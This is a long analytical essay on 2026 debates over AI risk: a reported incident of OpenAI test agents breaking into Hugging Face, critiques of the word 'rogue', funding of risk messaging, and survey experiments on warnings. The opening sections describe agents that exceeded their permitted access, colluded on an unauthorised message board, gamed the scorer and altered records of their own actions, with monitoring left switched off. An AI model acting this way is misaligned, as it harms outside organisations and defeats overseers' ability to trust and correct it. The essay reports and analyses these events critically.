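As in the drone case, the error started with the party best placed to know, and journalists repeated it accurately. Hugging Face also had to revise its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes edits in late July that corrected how long the attack had lasted and replaced a strong statement about an answer key with one about apparent connections. Revising early findings is good practice, but people who followed the story only in its first week would have missed these corrections, and some acted on the story within days. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that on 23 July two members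 of Congress introduced a bill that cited the attack as an example. It would oblige large AI companies to have a way of throttling their systems, and the case for this requirement does not depend on what the agents were looking for.

Corrections don't always make a story less alarming. The fuller account described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but had set up an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also tried to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

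A reassuring account from July held up less well than the story about stolen answers. Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. This claim rested partly on a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the records that OpenAI released in August, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, paused, and continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. These passages are weak evidence of motive, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents did not know they were hacking.

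### Cal Newport's rebuttals

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote one of the fullest rebuttals in late July. He began by explaining that a language model only produces text, so it cannot break into anything by itself. A separate program, called a harness, prompts the model for a plan, carries out each step with real tools, reports the result and prompts the model for the next step. In a hacking test, this loop runs without human supervision. In his account, the model produced an odd but rational plan, the harness "dutifully" tried to carry it out, and OpenAI had been careless about limiting what it could reach. Newport concluded that AIs "aren't going rogue" and that "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened".

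In a second essay later that summer, *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport blamed the models' training. A language model learns to produce plausible text, which does not necessarily follow human norms. A junior engineer who has to break into a test server understands that stealing the answers would defeat the purpose, but for a model the theft may be as plausible as any other plan. Newport compared long-running agents to a dog with a weed trimmer strapped to it. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars, whoever attached the trimmer is at fault.

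OpenAI's own report supports the charge of carelessness. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent using the message board in late May. When the company later ran the models with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anyone who took the July headlines to mean that the machines were unstoppable would have missed how much depended on ordinary precautions.

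Unpredictability is a weaker explanation for what the agents did. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. If the agents had been erratic, their discussions should have covered the tasks more evenly. Some of the difference may be because agents on impossible tasks kept working for longer and had more chances to misbehave. But the agents also consistently tried to get a score they could not earn honestly. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during training, and that the training had reinforced it.

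Newport's first essay appeared a month before these findings, so it can't fairly be faulted for omitting them, but it was still too confident given what was known at the time. OpenAI had already reported that its models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws at two companies, and had called the incident unprecedented. Newport anticipated this objection, arguing that breaking into servers was exactly what such systems were built to do and citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI staff were "unsurprised". One of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild" and was surprised by parts of it. People's surprise depends on what they expected, so the staff's lack of surprise doesn't show that the danger was small.

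The first essay also dismissed the idea of malicious intent in a language model as nonsensical. A commenter on Newport's site replied that malice isn't necessary, citing the "paperclip maximizer", an old thought experiment about an AI that does enormous harm while pursuing a harmless goal. Many safety researchers had been worried about this kind of failure, so ruling out malice does not answer their argument.

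Newport's argument in the second essay is more original. Tesla's self-driving software, the protein model AlphaFold and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, are all powerful, and none has started pursuing a goal of its own. Newport concludes that the problem lies with language models that write their own plans, and that companies should build other kinds of AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each of these systems does one job and has few chances to do anything else. One reader added that Alphabet, which owns AlphaFold's maker, could easily have used an approach not based on language models for general planning if it worked better.

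Later disclosures weakened the suggestion that little of note had happened. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, Google's into three companies and Meta's into one, all during security tests. An OpenAI agent also got into a public Australian portal for health statistics in June, though the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. These cases are less independent than they may appear, because one contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for Google and Meta, and the Meta episode involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. They show that such break-ins happened more than once, and they support Newport's complaint about badly designed tests.

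### What "rogue" means and who it blames

Much of the argument was about the word "rogue". The day after OpenAI's admission, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, objected that it makes the agent sound rebellious or malicious. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, agreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The word fits if it means only that a system acted outside the limits its operators had set, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. There is much less evidence that the agents had turned against their makers, since most of the misconduct served the task OpenAI had set.

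Woodward's version also omits that, according to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original challenge. This was far from a rebellion, and the agents often got in each other's way, but they did go beyond what they were asked to do.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think the word "rogue" helps OpenAI. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the Hugging Face incident. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an inquiry focused on the model's behavior may overlook the decisions of the managers who set up the tests. They object to "misaligned" and "autonomous" for the same reason. OpenAI's own description had shifted toward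 the models' behavior. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies.

The independent investigators' findings about the agents' reasoning support that change, though it may also be convenient for OpenAI. The change need not excuse the company. Dog owners are responsible for a dog that jumps the fence whether or not anyone calls it disobedient, and OpenAI chose to run these tests without the monitoring it already used elsewhere.

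## Records of who pays for and promotes claims about AI risk

The argument over the word "rogue" was partly about whom the word helps, and people ask the same about claims of AI risk in general. Some suspect companies of frightening the public to make their products look powerful, others suspect rich donors of funding alarming claims, and safety advocates suspect the industry of funding reassuring ones. Funding records, company statements and investigative reporting can show who paid for a message and what they stood to gain, but not whether the message is true, and they rarely show whether it changed anyone's mind.

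### Does fear sell the product?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the fullest case that extinction warnings work as advertising. AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so companies have to persuade investors and customers that it will be extraordinarily powerful. Warning that it could end humanity makes it sound that powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," writes Serazio, who studies media at Boston College. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A sincere warning about a real danger can still help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

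Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic statements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and steer regulation, "based on literally nothing". But the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier is at least some evidence that AI agents can escape their limits, though not that they will kill everyone. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

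Companies would presumably use danger in their advertisements if it attracted ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Suggested uses include organising a book club and writing a child's fan letter.

The argument is more plausible when applied to investors. Anthropic's record-setting share sale took place in November 2026, about ten weeks after Coxon's warning, so talk of extinction did not scare investors away. It is much harder to tell whether it attracted them, because they could also see the company's revenue and products. To find out, someone would have to compare how investors responded to warnings with how they responded to ordinary company news.

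A company could also gain through regulation. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, describes the share sale as "the culmination of a years-long campaign to influence AI regulation" and tilt the rules towards Anthropic. Regulation could favour Anthropic even if its executives mean what they say. If a safety rule cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would lose half. But the effect depends on the rule, since a ban on building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) would stop Anthropic along with everyone else.

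### What the warnings have cost

Executives' warnings about AI have given campaigners a reason to restrict the executives' own companies, which marketing is not normally meant to do. ControlAI cites warnings from AI companies' chief executives in arguing for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and it has used them to lobby politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the group recalls being told at the outset that no lawmaker would sign a statement mentioning extinction. One in three of those it met did sign, after hearing, among other things, "warnings from the very people developing advanced AI". ControlAI is reporting on its own success, and the figure doesn't show how much the executives' warnings contributed.

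Other parts of the industry act as if the warnings hurt them. The Washington Post reported in April 2026 that political committees backed by technology companies and investors call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of impeding American progress. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed doomers' rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. If extinction talk were good for the whole industry's business, the industry would have little reason to fight it. Such talk could still work as marketing for a company that presents itself as the careful one, even if it hurts the industry as a whole.

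People with nothing to sell have issued similar warnings. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design ever better machines would turn out well only if people could keep control of them. No company was selling such a machine at the time. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* quotes Stuart Russell telling members of the European Parliament that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control". PauseAI is a campaign group and chose a quotation that supports its position, but Russell is a university professor and does not run an AI company.

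Independent opinion is divided, though. The Washington Post report states that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. Academics also have interests, including their reputations and research grants, even if they hold no shares in AI companies.

Coxon's case shows how hard it is to work out what someone stands to gain from their claims about AI risk. Gizmodo reported that he left Anthropic before he had earned the right to keep his shares, which counts against a financial motive. But he had previously worked at OpenAI for about three years, and leaving without Anthropic shares doesn't rule out other investments in the industry. He also became famous and had a Wikipedia article by the next day. Fame could be a motive too, though few people would give up a well-paid job expecting 100 million views.

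### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a product and spreads them. Vice applied the idea to AI, social media and biogenetics in an interview with Vinsel. For example, an advertising company might boast that its software can change how people vote. A critic who warns that the software will destroy democracy repeats the company's claim as a danger without checking whether the software works. The company keeps its reputation for power and the critic gets an audience, even though the software may do very little.

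Whether a claim is criti-hype depends on how the critic got it, so an alarming conclusion isn't enough. A writer who repeats an executive's forecast of superintelligence as established fact is producing criti-hype. The outside investigators who read transcripts from OpenAI's agents were not. OpenAI invited them and supplied the records, but they examined the evidence themselves.

Audiences can reward this kind of exaggeration even when no company pays for it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, gave an example at an event covered by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The new title came from a real finding, but it drew attention to the most frightening part of an invented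 scenario. One video isn't enough to tell how much of the rise was due to the title, but Spartz thought the change had worked and offered it to other creators as a lesson.

### Philanthropic money

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traces the claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the lead writer of the technopanic paper. Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of organisations and estimated that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. Most of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's organisation Open Philanthropy, now called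 Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest donor.

The concentration of money is important because when a few people fund much of a field, their opinions about which dangers matter can become the field's opinions. But the $1 billion includes funding for technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, some of it at AI companies, so it isn't all spent on promotion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the organisations on the map use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt insists that the movement is "top down". A map of who funds whom can't settle this, because grantees who share a donor may have no contact with each other.

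The poll Sacks cited doesn't show that donations to AI safety groups shaped public opinion. It found that 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides those donations. For most of the past decade, the donors were also trying to persuade elite institutions, and they turned to mass audiences only recently. If their money had shaped public opinion, extinction should rank high among people's worries. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked it lowest, behind job losses and effects on relationships. That finding predates Coxon's post, and the group has a reason to argue that the public needs to hear more.

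The money may have had more influence in Washington. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers thought a network of congressional and agency staff, funded by hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, was skewing how policymakers discuss AI safety. One blamed the effect of "having that messaging constantly in your face", and asked to remain anonymous for fear of losing funding. If other sceptics keep quiet for the same reason, donors could narrow the debate without paying anyone to say anything. The evidence is a handful of interviews with people who already disagreed with the donors, so it can't show how common such silence is.

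The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* alleges that a $250,000 taxpayer-funded State Department report "appears to have doubled" as promotion for a new political committee, Americans for AI Safety. A publicly funded report should not serve as campaign material, but the word "appears" suggests that much of this claim is still unproven. The article also carries a correction about the role of two other organisations in AI policy.

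Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted strict AI laws, wrote that it had failed to get money from traditional donors for its lobbying in Congress and would close within 30 days without more funding. The donors may simply have thought little of the group's work, but its appeal still suggests that not every call to regulate AI is well funded.

Critics are right that the donors also have a conflict of interest. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, fund work on AI risk and were early investors in Anthropic. This could make the movement too gentle rather than too alarmist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who warns about AI, said there was a real risk of safety advocates being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly.

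### Sponsored videos, political committees and influencers

Safety groups now pay for popular media directly. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, in addition to the YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the first open letter of 2023, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe.

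The sponsorship did not make Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, agree with the sponsor. After the sponsored episode, he told the Post, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'". In unsponsored interviews on another channel, he spoke to critics of AI companies' hype and to a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The main spender on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections) that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI. Obsolete reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, is a "dark money" nonprofit, meaning that US law lets it keep its donors secret.

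In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that Build American AI was paying influencers. An agency had offered some influencers, including Lorenz, deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz describes a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers who praised American-made AI in front of a flag. The influencer labelled the post as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it.

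| Payer | Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, mostly effective altruists | Over $1 billion in total | Studying or reducing existential risk | Weiss-Blatt, in Roytburg |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000 a month, planned | AI safety media | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Leading the Future | $100 million | Elections | *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* |
| Greg Brockman | $25 million | Donation to Leading the Future | Obsolete |
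| Build American AI | $5,000 a video, offered | Posts about Chinese AI | Obsolete |

These sums can't be added up to find which side spends more on persuasion. The first sum covers many years and much besides advocacy, and Brockman's gift is part of Leading the Future's money. The Future of Life Institute's planned publicity budget is $1.2 million a year, less than a twentieth of what Brockman gave the super PAC. But a super PAC's advertisements don't have to mention AI. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Lehane helped create, attacked candidates without mentioning cryptocurrency. Such spending may frighten politicians without changing what voters think about AI.

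OpenAI denies any connection with this campaign. It told Wired that it had given Leading the Future and Build American AI no "funding or any other support", and it wrote in June that Brockman and his wife had donated in a personal capacity. But the Washington Post report listed OpenAI among the backers of such committees, and in June Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI again disputed. Lehane helped set up Leading the Future but told Wired he was "not involved" in running it. There is good evidence that OpenAI's executives supported the super PAC, but the evidence about the company itself is conflicting. Obsolete, whose writer is a critic of OpenAI with a book to promote, concludes that executives are deliberately keeping the company at a distance. One Washington policy strategist said congressional offices treat the super PAC's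 wishes as OpenAI's anyway.

### Baum's prediction about doubt

In 2018 Seth Baum argued that companies could use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science on smoking and cancer was unsettled and that governments should therefore wait. Fossil-fuel companies later did much the same with global warming. Baum distinguished honest scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which has another aim, such as preventing regulation. He thought AI was a good candidate for politicised scepticism because large companies would have profits to protect, they could quote plenty of existing sincere doubters, and nobody could settle the question about a technology that had never existed.

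Baum predicted that doubt about AI risk would become more political if regulation began to threaten profits. He did not claim that this was already happening on a large scale. In 2018 the sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was civil.

Later records support part of this prediction. Industry figures now pay for campaigns against regulation and the people who want it. Shortly before the Wired article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found that a contractor for Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said an outside vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had stopped working with the vendor. Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to an account on X called "Doomers are dumb".

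They connected it to a second account, "John Doomer", which posed as a supporter of the other side. This account claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, and it posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this sort of language for attacks on Altman. The findings don't link the account to the attacker. If the connection to Build American AI is right, some of the most extreme warnings online came from people paid to discredit such warnings, a tactic that the tobacco comparison doesn't cover. A researcher who attributed the account's posts to safety advocates would misjudge what those advocates believe.

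In other ways, the records don't match the tobacco model. The paid posts that Lorenz described were about China, and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists their themes as jobs, data privacy and national security. The posts were meant to replace one fear with another, whereas the tobacco companies argued that the evidence was uncertain. Many people who doubt that superintelligence is near have no link to this money, and their arguments aren't insincere just because a paid campaign repeats them.

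Baum's follow-up paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists as remedies reputational costs for people who spread falsehoods, action against companies that profit from calling their technology safe, and legal requirements like those a US court imposed on the tobacco industry. These could work against false statements about a product, but they would be dangerous for disputed judgements, because a court or a campaign would have to decide in advance who was right about superintelligence. Baum studied only doubt, but the definition also applies to politicised alarm, because someone who exaggerates a danger to get a law passed is also aiming at something other than a better understanding of it.

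### Was the September wave arranged?

Within three days of Coxon's resignation, Thorne (2026) suggested in *The Birth of a Panic* that someone had orchestrated the reaction, because media and legislators had amplified an unknown researcher at "dizzying speed". She quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who called nearly every recent moral panic "a politically funded operation". Thorne's own list of such panics includes climate change, COVID and the fear of nuclear energy. Organised groups campaign about real dangers as well as invented ones, so evidence of orchestration doesn't show whether a danger is real.

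Two more specific pieces of evidence deserve more weight. The Daily Wire noted that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive on Coxon's resignation the same evening. The newspaper must have known something beforehand, but people who want publicity often approach a reporter first. Later that month, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026) said that new reporting had revealed a PR firm's involvement, although Coxon had denied having outside help. If that is right, people have a reason to distrust his account of how the story spread. It would not show that anyone paid him to resign or told him what to believe, and it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction.

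The Washington Post had described much of the supposedly secret operation five months earlier. Its reporter attended the creators' event in Berkeley, and the groups discussed their budgets, sponsored videos and plans to reach the public. ControlAI published a record of briefing more than 200 parliamentarians and building a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers. Critics are right that the reaction in September was not wholly spontaneous, because advocates had spent years preparing politicians and creators to take such a warning seriously. Preparing them was different from arranging the event, though, and the groups did much of that preparation in public.

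Money is also a poor explanation for the size of the response. Obsolete argues that no fake grassroots campaign could produce over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. ControlAI's best-known paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, so matching Coxon's post would take more than 60 like it, even counting a YouTube view as equal to an X view. The safety groups were already paying for videos in February 2026, when Sharma's similar warning drew about 1 million views. The attack on Hugging Face, which came between the two resignations, may explain more of the difference than any PR firm could, though nobody has measured its effect.

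## Experiments on warnings about AI

A survey experiment can test whether a message changes people's minds, something funding records rarely show. Researchers recruit people, usually online, and randomly assign them to groups. Each group reads a different text, except for a control group, which reads a neutral text or none. Everyone then answers the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

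Random assignment justifies that conclusion. In ordinary life, people who read about extinction from AI are probably more worried about it to begin with, so comparing them with people who don't read about it shows little about the effect of reading. Random assignment spreads worried and sceptical people roughly evenly across the groups, and more evenly as the groups get larger. On a yes-or-no question that half of people would answer yes to, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points between two groups of 100, or more than about 4 points between two groups of 1,000.

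Results are harder to interpret without a control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event, which included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Estimates changed least among people who already knew the subject well. The event probably caused most of the rise, since little else could have changed between the two measurements, but some people may have given the answer they thought the hosts wanted. The audience had also chosen to attend and started with a high median estimate, so its response is a poor guide to how other people would react.

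### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Critics such as Kayser-Bril argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

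Three of the four groups in each study read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about existential threats, another about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

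Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. In Study 1, participants rated only capability. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two ratings because they realised people might be mixing likelihood and impact together in their answers about capability.

The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

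| What people rated | Study 1 (1–5 scale) | Study 2 (1–10 scale) | Study 3 (1–5 scale) | Study 3 (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18* | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest do not change. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

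The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and most of the estimates for present harms also went up. In all groups, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

One result does fit the distraction theory. In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). Study 3 found a small rise instead, but its margin of error allows for a fall of about 0.2 points. Weighted equally, the two studies give an average fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large effect on the reader but can't exclude a small one. The impact rating may also be a poor measure, because people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that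 of present ones, which is odd if they were thinking about the end of humanity.

Hoes and Gilardi's title is more definite than these figures. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went much further, rejecting the common claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms with the words "the claim simply is not true". This overstates a real finding, and it came from someone who wanted more attention for existential risk.

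The common claim is broader than anything these experiments tested. Kayser-Bril was writing about executives and governments, and an experiment on the public can't show how institutions divide their time and money. Ratings also can't show which danger people would act on, because someone can rate both as serious but have time to campaign on only one. And by February 2024, everyone in the control group had lived through almost a year of headlines about open letters and extinction. If that coverage had already distracted people from present harms, it would have affected all four groups, and comparing them could not have detected it.

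### Which warnings people say would move them

Even a warning that does no harm to other causes may fail to persuade anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

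Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranked worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

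Three messages are a small sample of what people could say about a theme. The mental health theme scored low because of one unpopular message, a first-person story about a chatbot therapist. One unusually good or bad message could also have skewed the score for the extinction theme.

The test also had no control group, so it ranks the messages without showing whether any of them works. Suppose that 4% of people would sign a petition with no message, 10% after a message about extinction and 12% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message, although it had more than doubled the number of signatures. The ranking would be the same if 12% would have signed with no message, but then the jobs message would have had no effect and the extinction message would have reduced signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give some reason to doubt the winning theme.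 Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they openly want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They believe the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last in the message test. But they had already chosen jobs and relationships as promising themes, based on an earlier Seismic survey, and they presented the test as validating that choice.

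Some of their advice could make public understanding worse. They note that people judge how common an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend telling vivid stories of present harm to raise the subject's profile, "regardless of how common they may be". Even if every story is true, the audience could end up with a false idea of the danger. Campaigners often make this complaint about extinction headlines, and it applies equally to warnings about harms that have already happened.

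### What people do after reading a warning

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes a randomised trial run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a group that studies campaigning. Each of the 3,467 British adults in the trial read about one of several harms from AI, and the researchers combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

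This result matches the American test on extinction but not on jobs, which ranked first there and in the middle here. The American test had no messages about the environment, and it measured which messages people found compelling. People may find a message about jobs compelling and then do nothing, as the American focus groups suggested. The index scores depend on how the researchers built the scale, so the extinction text's score of 14 doesn't mean that it produced a seventh as much action as the environmental text.

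The post's author argues that events confirm the ranking, but the comparison offered is much weaker evidence than the randomised trial. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania. Signing a petition takes far less time than attending a protest, and the author picked a successful petition from a large number of local disputes.

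*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, which Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Each person read one story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed an individual victim, and others described the scale of the problem with statistics. Concern rose after every story, but more after those about an individual victim, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

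The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. This result shows that a danger can move people before it has happened, which is evidence against the idea that warnings about the future are bound to fail. A single story can't prove that invented events persuade people better than real ones, especially when a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera. One commenter on the post objected to treating concern as the goal unless communicators also make sure that people have understood something true.

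### Does fear backfire when people can do nothing about it?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest psychological reasons why extinction messages performed poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. They argue that nuclear destruction was not remote from people's experience, because two cities had already suffered it and millions remembered the Second World War.

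Health researchers have much more evidence on how warnings affect people. They call a message a "fear appeal" if it stresses the harm people will suffer unless they follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total and found a modest but fairly dependable effect. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal ended up at about the 61st percentile of the comparison group.

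Many psychologists believed that fear appeals need to include a remedy. A statement that the recommended action works, such as a reminder that vaccination prevents tetanus, is called response efficacy, and a statement that the reader can take the action is called self-efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a strong and a weak version of the theory. In the strong version, frightening people without either kind of statement makes them less likely to take the recommended action. In the weak version, the message still works but less well. The data supported only the weak version, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

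In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined the two kinds of efficacy statement separately, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more influence when they included a statement that the recommended action works. Adding a statement that the reader was able to take the action made no detectable difference.

Other reviews are less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that messages that caused strong fear but gave little sense of a remedy produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding or rejecting the message. This can be consistent with the later result, because a message can drive some readers away and still persuade more people than it loses. *Fear and Death* (2013), a conference paper on messages about dying, found that messages backfired when they offered little remedy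 and only hinted at death. Extinction warnings usually state the threat outright, so that result may not apply to them. Tannenbaum and colleagues, whose review included 89 studies that explicitly involved death, found no support for three predictions from terror management theory, the theory of death avoidance that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on. Those predictions concerned when mentioning death would make a message more or less effective, so their failure weakens the explanation for AI but doesn't disprove it.

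There is little evidence on whether warnings change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals had larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis that found no reliable effect on behaviour, but it included only eight comparisons.

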